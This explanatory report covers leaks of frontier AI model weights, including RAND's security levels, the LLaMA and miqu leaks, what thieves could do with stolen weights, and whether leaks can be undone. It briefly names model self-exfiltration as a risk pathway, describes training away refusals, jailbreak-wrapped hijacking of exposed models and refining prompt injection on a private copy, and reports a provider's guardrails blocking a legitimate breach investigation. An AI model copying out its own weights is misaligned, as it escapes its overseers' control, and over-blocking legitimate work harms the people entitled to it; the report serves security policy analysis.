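# Leaks of frontier AI model weights: the harm to national security, whether it can be undone, and the penalties proposed

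## What model weights are and how they can leak

A weight leak occurs when an AI model's weights leave its developer's control without authorisation, through theft, disclosure or accident. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The weights and the model's code are all the software needed to run it. Weights are stored in a file, so anyone who gains access to the file can copy them. Concern about leaks centres on frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

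For a long time, people worried about leaks mostly because a competitor might get an expensive product for free. Leaks have since become a matter of national security because malicious people could use the models to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations. It also reports that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons.

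### The file and what went into it

A language model is a long chain of multiplications and additions. Text is converted to numbers, each layer of the model combines these with its weights and passes the result to the next layer, and the last layer outputs a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one). At the start of training, the weights are close to random and the predictions are useless. The training program measures the error on a batch of text and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error, replacing a weight w with w − η·(∂L/∂w), where L is the error and η is a small step size. After enough repetitions, the weights encode the model's abilities. People can use the model even though they can't tell what it can do by reading the weights.

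A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That is a large file, but it fits on a small drive sold in ordinary shops.

Much later discussion draws on *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. They singled out the weights among an AI company's possible secrets because the file condenses nearly everything that makes a frontier model hard to build, including the computing power, the training data and the know-how to use them. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, took thousands of GPU-years by one estimate (a GPU-year is one specialised chip working for a year) and reportedly cost $78 million. Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. GPT-4's training data was rumoured to exceed ten terabytes. These figures are old, and training costs have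 surely grown.

Someone with the file skips all of that. According to RAND, they need only computing power and the model's architecture to use it. The computing power is for inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs. RAND's study put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The architecture is the plan of how the model's layers fit together. Developers find it harder to protect than the weights because many employees need to know it, an engineer can memorize it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

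### Closed and open-weight models

Most people who use a frontier model don't have access to its weights. They type into an app, or their software sends a request over the internet, and the developer's servers run the model and send back the answer. A model available only in this way is called closed. Every request passes through machines the developer controls, so the developer can screen it, log it, refuse it or block the customer. These measures, along with training the model to decline certain requests, are the model's safeguards.

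The weights contain only the effects of that training. The rest is outside them, and a developer can change it without altering the model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to a security blog's commentary on the company's periodic account of its own risks, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic sells Fable 5 generally, with broader classifiers (programs that inspect traffic and block some of it), and provides Mythos 5 only to invited organisations. Anyone who had the weights file would have the model behind both products, without the classifiers on either.

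Developers of open-weight models publish the weights on purpose. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts such models for download, investigated an AI-driven break-in to its own systems. Its staff first tried to analyse the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events with a closed frontier model, but the provider's guardrails blocked the queries because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* reports that the staff then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. They ran it on their own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. A criminal can also download the model and run it without a provider blocking the queries.

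### Private theft, public leak, and two things that are neither

In a private theft, one actor obtains the weights and keeps them to itself, whereas after a public leak anyone can download them. A spy agency would usually prefer a private theft, because publishing the file would give away its advantage and alert the victim. The victim may otherwise never find out, because copying the file leaves the original in place. A public leak gives the weights to people who could not have stolen them themselves, and the developer can learn of it from news reports. A private theft can become a public leak if the thief publishes the file or loses control of it, but a public leak cannot become private again.

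Unauthorised use of a model is much less serious than a leak of its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that software uses to call a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the key opened several models, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, which was accessible for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of the tip. Because the contractors had used the model but never had its weights, the company could end the matter by cutting off their access.

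People also confuse distillation with a weight leak, which is more understandable because distillation transfers some of a model's ability. To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts, collects the answers, and trains another model on them. The developer never obtains the original weights, and has to supply a base model and the computing power to train it. The resulting model has different weights, and how well it imitates the original depends on how much of the original's behaviour the answers revealed.

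*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts a distillation attack as successful only if it gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and yields a real improvement on tests of coding, cyber-offence or biology. Anthropic's main defence is to rewrite the model's visible reasoning as shorter summaries, since an imitator learns more from the reasoning than from answers alone. When Anthropic tested this by training base models on transcripts, the summaries clearly reduced the gains on coding and cyber tasks, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic does not yet regard the defence as highly robust.

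American developers have repeatedly accused Chinese ones of the practice. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in January 2025, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic named both DeepSeek and Moonshot in September 2026. If the accusations are right, these firms obtained something valuable, but they did not obtain Claude or ChatGPT themselves.

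### The ways out

An outside intruder has to break into the developer's network, find the weights and move terabytes of data out unnoticed. An insider faces fewer obstacles, because engineers who train or serve a model may need access to the systems that hold it. One of them might copy the weights for money, out of conviction or under pressure from a foreign government. Companies respond by limiting what each employee knows. From the summer of 2024, OpenAI restricted information about new algorithms to small groups, and staff on the model that became o1 had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office, the Ukrainian outlet Babel reported in July 2025, citing the Financial Times. Insider espionage can also target things other than weights. When prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 over a recording device in a conference room, the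 company said it had no indication that he had taken any weights (The Korea Times, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026).

Weights can also leak through a developer's partners. Developers rent computing power from cloud companies, and the weights have to be on the computers that run the model, so their security may depend on a firm that did not build it. Some developers also give copies to outside researchers or early customers, who can pass them on. Weights can leak by accident too. An employee can upload the file to the wrong place or leave a storage server open to the internet, and whether the weights leak then depends on whether the developer or an outsider notices first.

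A model might also copy its own weights out of the developer's systems. Anthropic calls this self-exfiltration and includes it among the eight risk pathways that *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) discusses.

### RAND's five security levels

To allow comparison between companies, RAND's researchers first catalogued the ways of attack and then asked which attackers could carry out each one. The catalogue lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories (RAND, 2024), ranging from simple social engineering to a military takeover of the site. The team included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of those experts vouched for cases that are not public.

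RAND's estimates of attackers' capabilities are rough averages of expert opinion. They draw on 32 interviewees, most of whom commented on a minority of the attack vectors. RAND gave an amateur a less than 20 percent chance of discovering and exploiting a weakness in the software that runs a model, and the best-resourced state a more than 80 percent chance. The estimates are good enough to rank attackers, but it would be a mistake to treat them as measured frequencies.

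RAND sorted attackers into five classes and matched a security level to each, from SL1 to SL5. A company reaches a level when its protections would probably defeat the attackers in the matching class.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who take opportunities as they come and put limited effort into any one target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
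| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

Moving from SL3 to SL4 means a company must defend against governments as well as criminals. SL5 requires some measures that were not yet feasible when the study came out. Companies also face a commercial obstacle near the top of the scale. The surest way to protect a file is to disconnect the machines that hold it from the internet, but a company that sells access to a model needs it online around the clock.

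### How well developers guard their weights now

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to its summary in Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, who served on the White House National Security Council and has studied the companies' security practices, told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what it takes to withstand China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do far more and should be required to. Both remarks appear in Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

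Neither account identifies who assessed the companies or how, and RAND offered its levels as guidelines, with no body to certify them. For Anthropic, however, the rating fits what the company had already disclosed. Its August 2026 risk report describes protections against cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage, but excludes sophisticated insiders and governments that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets that higher standard (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*). The protections it describes roughly match SL3, though they may fall slightly short because they exclude sophisticated insiders. How much that exclusion matters depends on who counts as a sophisticated insider, since an engineer at a cloud host could have a better opportunity to steal the weights than most of Anthropic's own employees.

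Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights. Two people must approve access to them, staff use hardware security keys, and users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Another control caps the rate at which data can leave the network, so larger files take longer to steal. At a hypothetical cap of ten megabytes a second, a one-terabyte file would take about 28 hours to copy out, giving the security team that long to notice. Outsiders will find it harder to judge how well the controls work because Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them and did not identify which six.

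Anthropic also expects model weights to become harder to protect. New data centres come online at providers with uneven security, and attackers gain from better AI faster than defences mature. Its last reason is that stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive to anyone who wants the model without its safeguards as the company closes off distillation and checks its customers more strictly.

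OpenAI has been less specific. According to Babel, in 2025 it kept much of its technology on offline systems and let nothing connect to the internet without specific approval. In August 2026, as it prepared a model called Astra with unusually strong hacking ability, OpenAI announced enhanced weight protections and encryption, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Later that month, after tracing the July break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents, it said it was further controlling access to weights. It also describes layers of access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and insider-risk programmes. OpenAI does not give its level on RAND's scale or name the attackers it expects to stop in any of these statements. The claim that it is at or below SL3 therefore rests on the Financial Times' sources and on Rosen.

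Rosen says that reaching a higher level of security would require companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and reduce employees' access, among other measures. She acknowledged that such steps could slow the development of new models. She also thinks the companies would need help from the government, including classified assessments of who is trying to break in.

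### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model

Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had already counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a leading model leaking irreversibly, but both models leaked publicly after their developers shared them with outsiders, without anyone having to break in. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 after Meta gave it to approved researchers. A model by the French company Mistral leaked after Mistral gave it to an early customer, and the company's chief executive confirmed the leak in early 2024.

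The lack of publicly known private thefts is weaker evidence than it seems that none have happened. Public leaks are easy to see, but a thief who keeps the weights private has every reason to stay quiet, and the victim may not notice the theft or may prefer not to disclose it. If a state had stolen a frontier model in 2025, the public record might well contain no sign of it.

No frontier developer appears to have confirmed a theft of its weights between then and early December 2026. The closest case was at Fireworks AI, an American startup that runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. In November 2026 the company confirmed that intruders had gained access to some customers' secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights, according to the Taiwanese report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). In the first of two intrusions, in early October, someone used the company's internal credentials.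 In the second, on 24 October, attackers came in through an outside cloud provider that hosted its development machines.

Accounts differ on which of the two intrusions exposed the weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, ties the partial models to the first intrusion, while the Russian business magazine Инк ties them to the second. None of the three accounts describes the weights as those of a frontier model. Fireworks mainly serves open-weight models, so some of what the intruders reached may have been customers' adaptations of already public files. An incomplete set of weights also may not run.

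## What someone holding stolen weights can do with them

Someone who has a complete set of weights can run the model without an account, a customer check or any risk of a ban, and the developer can't see their requests. If the developer discovers a new kind of abuse, it can tighten the filters on its own servers, but this doesn't affect a copy running elsewhere.

Criminals already hijack other people's models to get these advantages. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec put a decoy online that looked like an unprotected AI service, and attackers sent it the complete instructions for an automated hacking agent. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the instructions were for the model to find targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000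 steps without human approval. This approach makes the model's owner pay for the computing and lets the attackers avoid a provider's bans. The decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them from people looking for exposed models or configuration files, or trying out stolen API keys.

A hijacked model is less useful than a stolen one because the owner can notice the bill and cut off access. The attackers also had to put their requests inside a jailbreak, a prompt meant to keep a model from refusing, because the commercial models they hoped to reach were still trained to refuse. A group with its own copy could remove that training.

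### Loss of safeguards

Someone holding the weights of Fable 5, Anthropic's generally available model, would not have to get past its classifiers, because they aren't in the weights file. The classifiers flag requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and work on building frontier AI. When the cyber classifiers flag a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), several groups tried to get past the cyber safeguards, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Anthropic concluded that breaking them is extremely difficult, though not impossible.

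Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but someone who holds the weights can train the refusals away, at very little cost compared with training the model in the first place. Mistral published the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026, and reports that the model refuses 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests on average. Other developers' open models scored between 51 and 94 percent on the same tests. Those figures describe the models as released, before any such retraining. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that methods such as fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) are cheap and simple enough for small teams or even individuals to strengthen public models. That point is about adding capability, but developers teach models to refuse with the same kind of training,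 so undoing it should be cheap too.

Mistral warns that the safeguards on its own servers do not automatically carry over to copies that customers host, and that those customers must build their own safeguards, according to the Russian article *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров*. CBS News covered the general problem for a wider audience in the same month, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

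A stolen closed model could be worse in one respect than an open model of equal ability, because its developer may have left dangerous abilities in the weights. Anthropic never meant to release the weights of Mythos 5, so it could rely on its servers to control who used such abilities. Mistral knew before it published Large 4 that strangers would alter it, and could have held back anything it thought too dangerous to release.

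### Retraining, distilling and studying the model

A holder can also train the model further for their own purposes. Mistral's Large 4 shows how much a short period of training can change a finished model. The company opened a preview on 6 October, trained the model for three more weeks by reinforcement learning (in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success), and released the weights on 29 October. Mistral reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of finishing tasks by typing commands, rose from 28 to 41 percent in that time.

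Few thieves could match this, since Mistral has a research staff and its own data centres. Training also takes more memory than running the model, because the machines must store pending changes to the weights as well as the weights. Less demanding methods train only a small set of added weights. A fraud gang could use one to make a model better at writing convincing messages in a particular language, without improving it at anything else.

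Stolen weights also make distillation easier. An outsider distilling a closed model has to collect its answers through accounts that the developer can detect and close. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that developers may be able to stop such direct attempts fairly easily, but have more trouble with imitators who buy other people's conversations with a model. Someone with the weights can generate as many answers as their hardware allows and see the model's full reasoning, which Anthropic shows its customers only in summary. They can also record the probability the model assigned to every possible next token, which gives an imitating model more to learn from than the chosen token alone.

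Someone holding stolen weights can distill the model, which means training another model to imitate it, usually to get a smaller one that costs less to run. A company might also do this to hide where its product came from, since nobody can prove the theft by comparing a distilled model's file with the original.

Finally, the holder can study the model to attack other people who rely on it. Businesses connect models to their email, documents and payment systems, and an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or message, hoping the model will follow them. This is called prompt injection, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside test of resistance to it. An attacker who works through the developer's servers leaves a record of every failed attempt, which the developer can respond to. With a private copy, the attacker can try millions of variations unobserved,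 inspect the model's internal calculations to see why one nearly worked, and use only the finished attack on a real target. The attack may still fail against the classifiers and other defences around the commercial product, which the attacker can't test in the same way.

### What the file does not contain

The weights come from a long research effort, and most of what went into it stays with the developer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues focus on "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some concern training, such as how to lay out a model or clean its data. Others improve a model after its main training or make it run faster. From 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

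Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability", while an insight gives a "generative advantage" because a developer can apply it to one model after another. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A spy who had learned the method before its publication would not have gained a model, but could have improved every language model they trained afterward.

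Some people consider certain insights into training models more valuable strategically than any single model. That seems right for a rival developer but for almost no one else. A criminal who wants to hack a bank next month, for example, would rather have the weights, because a training recipe is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. A thief who lacks these could still sell the recipe to someone who has them.

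An engineer who works out the architecture from the file may recognise a new design, but the file won't show how the developer selected its data, in what order it trained the model on different material, or which ideas it tried and abandoned. Spies can get those insights in other ways. The 20 experts RAND consulted thought that attackers at every level of skill could get insights through people, for instance from careless conversations. At OpenAI, anybody with access to the code could see the technical details behind many projects, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. A state that can steal the weights may well steal the insights too, but that would take a second theft.

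The holder also lacks the training data. A model can reproduce fragments of it, but nobody can recover all of it from the weights. The developer's serving software, which spreads a large model over many processors and answers many users at once, is missing too. There are free alternatives such as vLLM, whose page *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* gives the settings for running Mistral's previous large model on eight processors. Nobody has written public settings for a closed model with an unpublished design, so the holder would have to steal the developer's code or write a replacement.

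A stolen model can cost more to run without the developer's serving software, since good serving software gets far more output from the same machines. Developers also give a model tools that let it search, run programs and keep track of long tasks, which RAND counts among a developer's valuable insights. Without these tools, a stolen model could do noticeably worse than the original product.

The thief also does not get the next model. Someone who had stolen the preview of Large 4 on 6 October would have had an outdated version by the end of the month, and would have lacked Mistral's staff to update it. Building the capacity to develop models can cost much more than producing one model. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's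 total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The comparison is loose, since the hardware serves many models, but it suggests that a developer needs far more than the weights of one finished model.

### A worked example: Mistral Large 4

The sizes of closed frontier models are not public, so this section uses Mistral Large 4 as a stand-in. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters (individual weights), with 52 billion active for each token. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives 49 billion active, or 52 billion with the layers that turn text into numbers and back. The active share is small because Mistral divided much of the model into 128 specialised parts, called experts, and only four of them, plus one that always runs, work on each token (news.at, *Mistral Large 4*). The machine must still keep all 128 in memory because the next token may need different ones, so memory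 is the main obstacle to running the model.

At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the file takes up 1.05 terabytes. Moving it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes

1.05 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,400 seconds,

or about 2.3 hours. That fits practical experience with the previous model, whose 675-gigabyte file takes one to two hours to download according to Spheron, a company that rents out processors.

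NVIDIA's H200, a common data-centre processor, has 141 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, about 78 more than the weights take up. The remaining memory has to hold everything else, including the data stored for each conversation, so the server can run the model but can't handle many long conversations at once. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 processors of a newer type, but one copy can run on these eight.

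Rental prices for these processors change with supply. At an assumed $4 per processor per hour, the server costs $32 an hour, or $768 a day, and each extra dollar on the hourly rate per processor adds $192 a day. The output is harder to estimate. NVIDIA reports that its newer GB200 systems produce more than 5 million tokens per second per megawatt with Mistral's previous large model, up to ten times as many as the H200. A tenth of that is 500,000, which would give an eight-processor server drawing ten kilowatts about 5,000 tokens per second. Large 4 has 52 billion active parameters, compared with the older model's 41 billion, which lowers the estimate to about 3,900 tokens per second, or 340 million a day.

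The real figure would probably be well below that, because NVIDIA measured a carefully tuned system and the shortage of spare memory would slow the server down. Mistral charges $2.10 per million tokens of output, so even 340 million tokens would cost about $714, slightly less than the assumed rent. A thief would therefore save little or nothing by running a stolen copy of a model like this one. The reason to do it would be to escape the developer's control. Savings could be larger for a closed model whose developer charges far more than the model costs to run.

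Someone with the weights can shrink the file by storing each parameter less precisely. According to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, a 4-bit version of Large 4 takes up about 610 gigabytes and needs four newer NVIDIA processors. No Mac has enough memory for it. Cruder versions at about 2 bits take up between 302 and 378 gigabytes and would fit on a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory, but nobody has published measurements of how much ability the model loses through compression.

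A closed frontier model could be several times larger than Large 4. At three times the size, the file would take seven hours to move over the same connection, and the model would need three such servers. That is still a small amount of equipment for an organisation of any size.

### Who could run it

The table applies the example to four kinds of holder. The server counts illustrate what each might plausibly run, and the outputs are based on the optimistic estimate of 340 million tokens per server per day.

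| Holder | Hardware | Output per day, at most | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | One rented server for a few days, or a costly desktop with a compressed copy | 340 million tokens | Skill and money |
| Criminal group | Ten rented servers | 3.4 billion | Staying hidden from the firms that rent them out |
| Company | A hundred servers, its own or leased | 34 billion | The law, and employees who might talk |
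| State | 475 servers, as many as 3,800 processors would fill | 160 billion | Chips, and other uses for them |

What an individual can do with stolen weights depends heavily on whether the leak is public. If it is, volunteers would probably adapt free serving software to the model and share compressed versions, and someone might run it as an underground service for people who can't run it themselves. A lone thief who kept the weights private would have to do all the engineering alone.

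A criminal group could pay to rent the servers with the proceeds of one successful extortion. It would have to get them without drawing attention, and a cloud company that learned what was running on its machines could cut off the group's access. Hijacking computers, as criminals do to mine cryptocurrency, would not help much. The mining software that reached Symantec's decoy looked for servers connected to security cameras, and those servers have far too little memory for a frontier model.

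A company has the engineers and probably the computers to use stolen weights, but it can't easily sell the result because the developer or a customer might recognise the model. It runs less risk of exposure if it uses the model internally or distils it into another one. A state has less reason to worry about courts and can assign people to the work for years. Its main constraint is the number of advanced processors it can spare, which for China depends partly on American export controls.

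### How much harm a model without safeguards could do

The people most worried about weight leaks usually have hacking and biological weapons in mind. For hacking, the gap between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 roughly shows what a thief would gain over a paying customer. A customer who asks Fable 5 for an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) gets about as much help as Opus 4.8 would give, while a thief would get Mythos 5. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 at tasks such as developing exploits. Test scores don't measure how many more real break-ins would follow, but Mistral accepts that even its much less capable Large 4 could make real attacks easier, news.at reports.

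The best experimental evidence on biology concerns novices. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Everyone could use the internet. One group of 77 could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, while the other 76 could use no AI models. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless stand-in, received no instructions and had to work out which materials they needed.

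The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). People in the AI group tended to get further through the individual steps. More of them also succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but that difference was not significant either. In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

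Only nine people finished in total, so the trial could not have detected a modest effect on completion. But it is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn a beginner into a competent virologist within two months. In the chat logs, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, which may partly explain the result. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial ended in August 2025, almost ten months before Anthropic released Mythos 5, and newer models may no longer make those mistakes.

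Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 is more worrying. The company uses two levels of biological and chemical risk, which it defines in its card for the later Mythos 5.1. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model, the higher level, could stand in for the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as CB-1 and judged that it had not reached CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". By uplift, Anthropic means help towards serious harm that the person could not have got from other sources.

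Treating a model as CB-1 is partly a precaution. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic finds it "difficult to say" whether people with an undergraduate's technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to make such weapons. The statement about well-resourced groups is firmer, and it doesn't conflict with the trial. A group with money can easily afford the servers, and it can also buy equipment and hire trained biologists, who have much of the practical skill that the novices lacked. jc-aiwiki, an unofficial summary of the card, mentions a tabletop study in which teams of generalist biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed teams of specialists. But a tabletop study only tests plans on paper, and people who plan such work well may still fail in a laboratory, as nearly all of Hong's participants did.

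## Whether a leak can be undone

People who write about weight leaks usually call them irreversible. MIRI (2024), a Californian institute that studies catastrophic risks from AI, told the US Department of Commerce that releasing weights is "an irreversible action". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) wrote in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Both sources were discussing deliberate publication, but a public leak makes the weights just as widely available.

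The word "irreversible" can mean that nobody can recall the copies, that nobody can stop the holders from using the model, or that nobody can repair the damage they do with it. One of these can be true without the others. A company can't recall a leaked list of passwords, for example, but it can make the list useless by changing the passwords. Leaked weights are harder to deal with because they keep working whatever the developer does.

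### Recalling the copies

A leak can conceivably be undone only if the thief has kept the weights private. If an engineer copies the weights to a drive and the police seize it the next morning, the leak may well be over, but the developer can't be sure because the engineer could have made a second copy.

The chances of undoing a leak are much worse if the thief is a foreign government. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) considered how the US government could respond if a state stole the weights of a very powerful model, probably with an insider's help. They found few options once the weights are gone, and thought the US might need to coordinate with every actor that holds them. If the thief keeps the weights private, that could be a single government, so negotiation is at least possible. But a government that agreed to delete its copy could secretly keep another,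 and inspectors would have to look for a file that fits on a small drive.

After a public leak, nobody knows who has a copy. Both known leaks of leading models were public, and neither developer got its model back.

### The LLaMA leak of March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. The company published the code for running them but gave the weights only to people it approved case by case. Fortune (2023) described the recipients as researchers and government organisations.

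On 3 March, a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent link to the entire package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. A torrent has no central server. People who download it also send pieces of it to one another, so every new download can add another source. The four models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, or about 236 gigabytes in total at two bytes per weight. A home connection of 100 megabits per second could download all of it in a little over five hours.

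Someone then proposed on Meta's public code page for LLaMA that the company add the torrent link to its own instructions. The next day another user suggested adding links to copies on Hugging Face. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended how the company had released the model, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

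Meta filed its first takedown requests on 6 March, and Hugging Face removed the copies. On 20 March a firm acting for Meta sent GitHub, a code-sharing site, a copyright notice about llama-dl. This project contained a short program that downloaded LLaMA from elsewhere. The firm alleged that most of the project's forks, which are copies made by other GitHub users, infringed too. GitHub therefore acted within a day against all 403 repositories in the network, according to its note on the notice from Meta (2023).

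Both sites did what Meta asked. The notices made LLaMA harder for newcomers to find, and probably discouraged companies that didn't want a legal dispute with Meta. But the torrent had no host that Meta could send a notice to, and many people had already downloaded the model.

Other people then made the leaked weights more useful. On 10 March, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that can run such models on ordinary computers. At four bits per weight, the smallest LLaMA model takes up about 3.5 gigabytes, which a laptop can hold in memory. The same month, researchers at Stanford published Alpaca, a cheap recipe that anyone with the leaked weights could use to train that model to follow instructions.

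On 18 July, four and a half months after the leak, Meta published the weights of Llama 2, the next generation, under a licence that allowed many commercial uses. After that, few people had reason to look for the leaked version.

Observers at the time expected misuse. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta on 6 June 2023 to ask how it had assessed the risks, and listed spam, fraud, malware and harassment among their concerns (US Senate, 2023). They added that such models, once public, "will always be available to bad actors", according to MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release*.

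The senators were right about availability, but nobody appears to have documented serious harm that depended on the leaked copies. As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of any open-weight model. They mention an allegation that Meta's open-weight models had been used for Chinese military purposes in breach of the licence. It is hard to blame the leak for this, since Meta was by then giving away better models.

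The LLaMA leak is reassuring only about models as weak as LLaMA. LLaMA matched or beat much larger models of its time, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, but MIRI thought even the systems of early 2024 probably lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe. The leak is much better evidence about how copies spread, because people can share a dangerous file the same way as a harmless one.

### The miqu leak of January 2024

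In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b, and word of it spread on 4chan. In most of hobbyists' early tests it matched or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published. On one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4, according to The Decoder. Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose, because the company liked to release models without fanfare.

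Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked the file, VentureBeat reported. It was a compressed version of an old model that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. Mensch commented under the upload, suggesting that the poster might consider attribution, but he seems not to have demanded the file's removal.

Mistral had also put a watermark in the model. A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets a developer recognise its own work, and if each customer's copy has a different one, the developer can tell whose copy leaked. This may make a customer's employees more careful, but it doesn't disable the leaked copy.

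As with LLaMA, no serious harm from miqu seems to be on record. Mistral could be relaxed about the leak of an old model because it was already giving away others of similar ability. A company that considered a model too dangerous to publish would be in a far worse position if that model leaked, and would have no better way of getting the copies back.

### Limiting what holders can do

A developer can't recall leaked copies of a model, though it may still hope to make them less useful. It also can't ban the people who misuse those copies, in the way that CBS News reports Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

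The Department of Commerce asked whether anyone could regain control over weights that were already widely available. MIRI answered that there was likely no way, unless the developer had prepared the model in advance using methods still being researched. The table includes these methods and the others people most often suggest.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Use after a public leak | Use against a state with a secret copy |
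|---|---|---|---|
| Early detection | In use | Warns people to prepare | Little, unless the victim notices the theft |
| Removal from hosting sites | In use | Makes the file harder to find | None |
| Denial of computing power | Partly in use, through export controls on chips | Hinders groups that must rent servers | Limits how many copies the state can run |
| Encrypted weights that only approved chips can unlock | Available, but not yet standard | None once a decrypted copy is out | Protects a stolen file only while the state lacks the key |
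| Models that work only on particular hardware | Research | Could make the file useless elsewhere | Uncertain, since a state could try to adapt the model |

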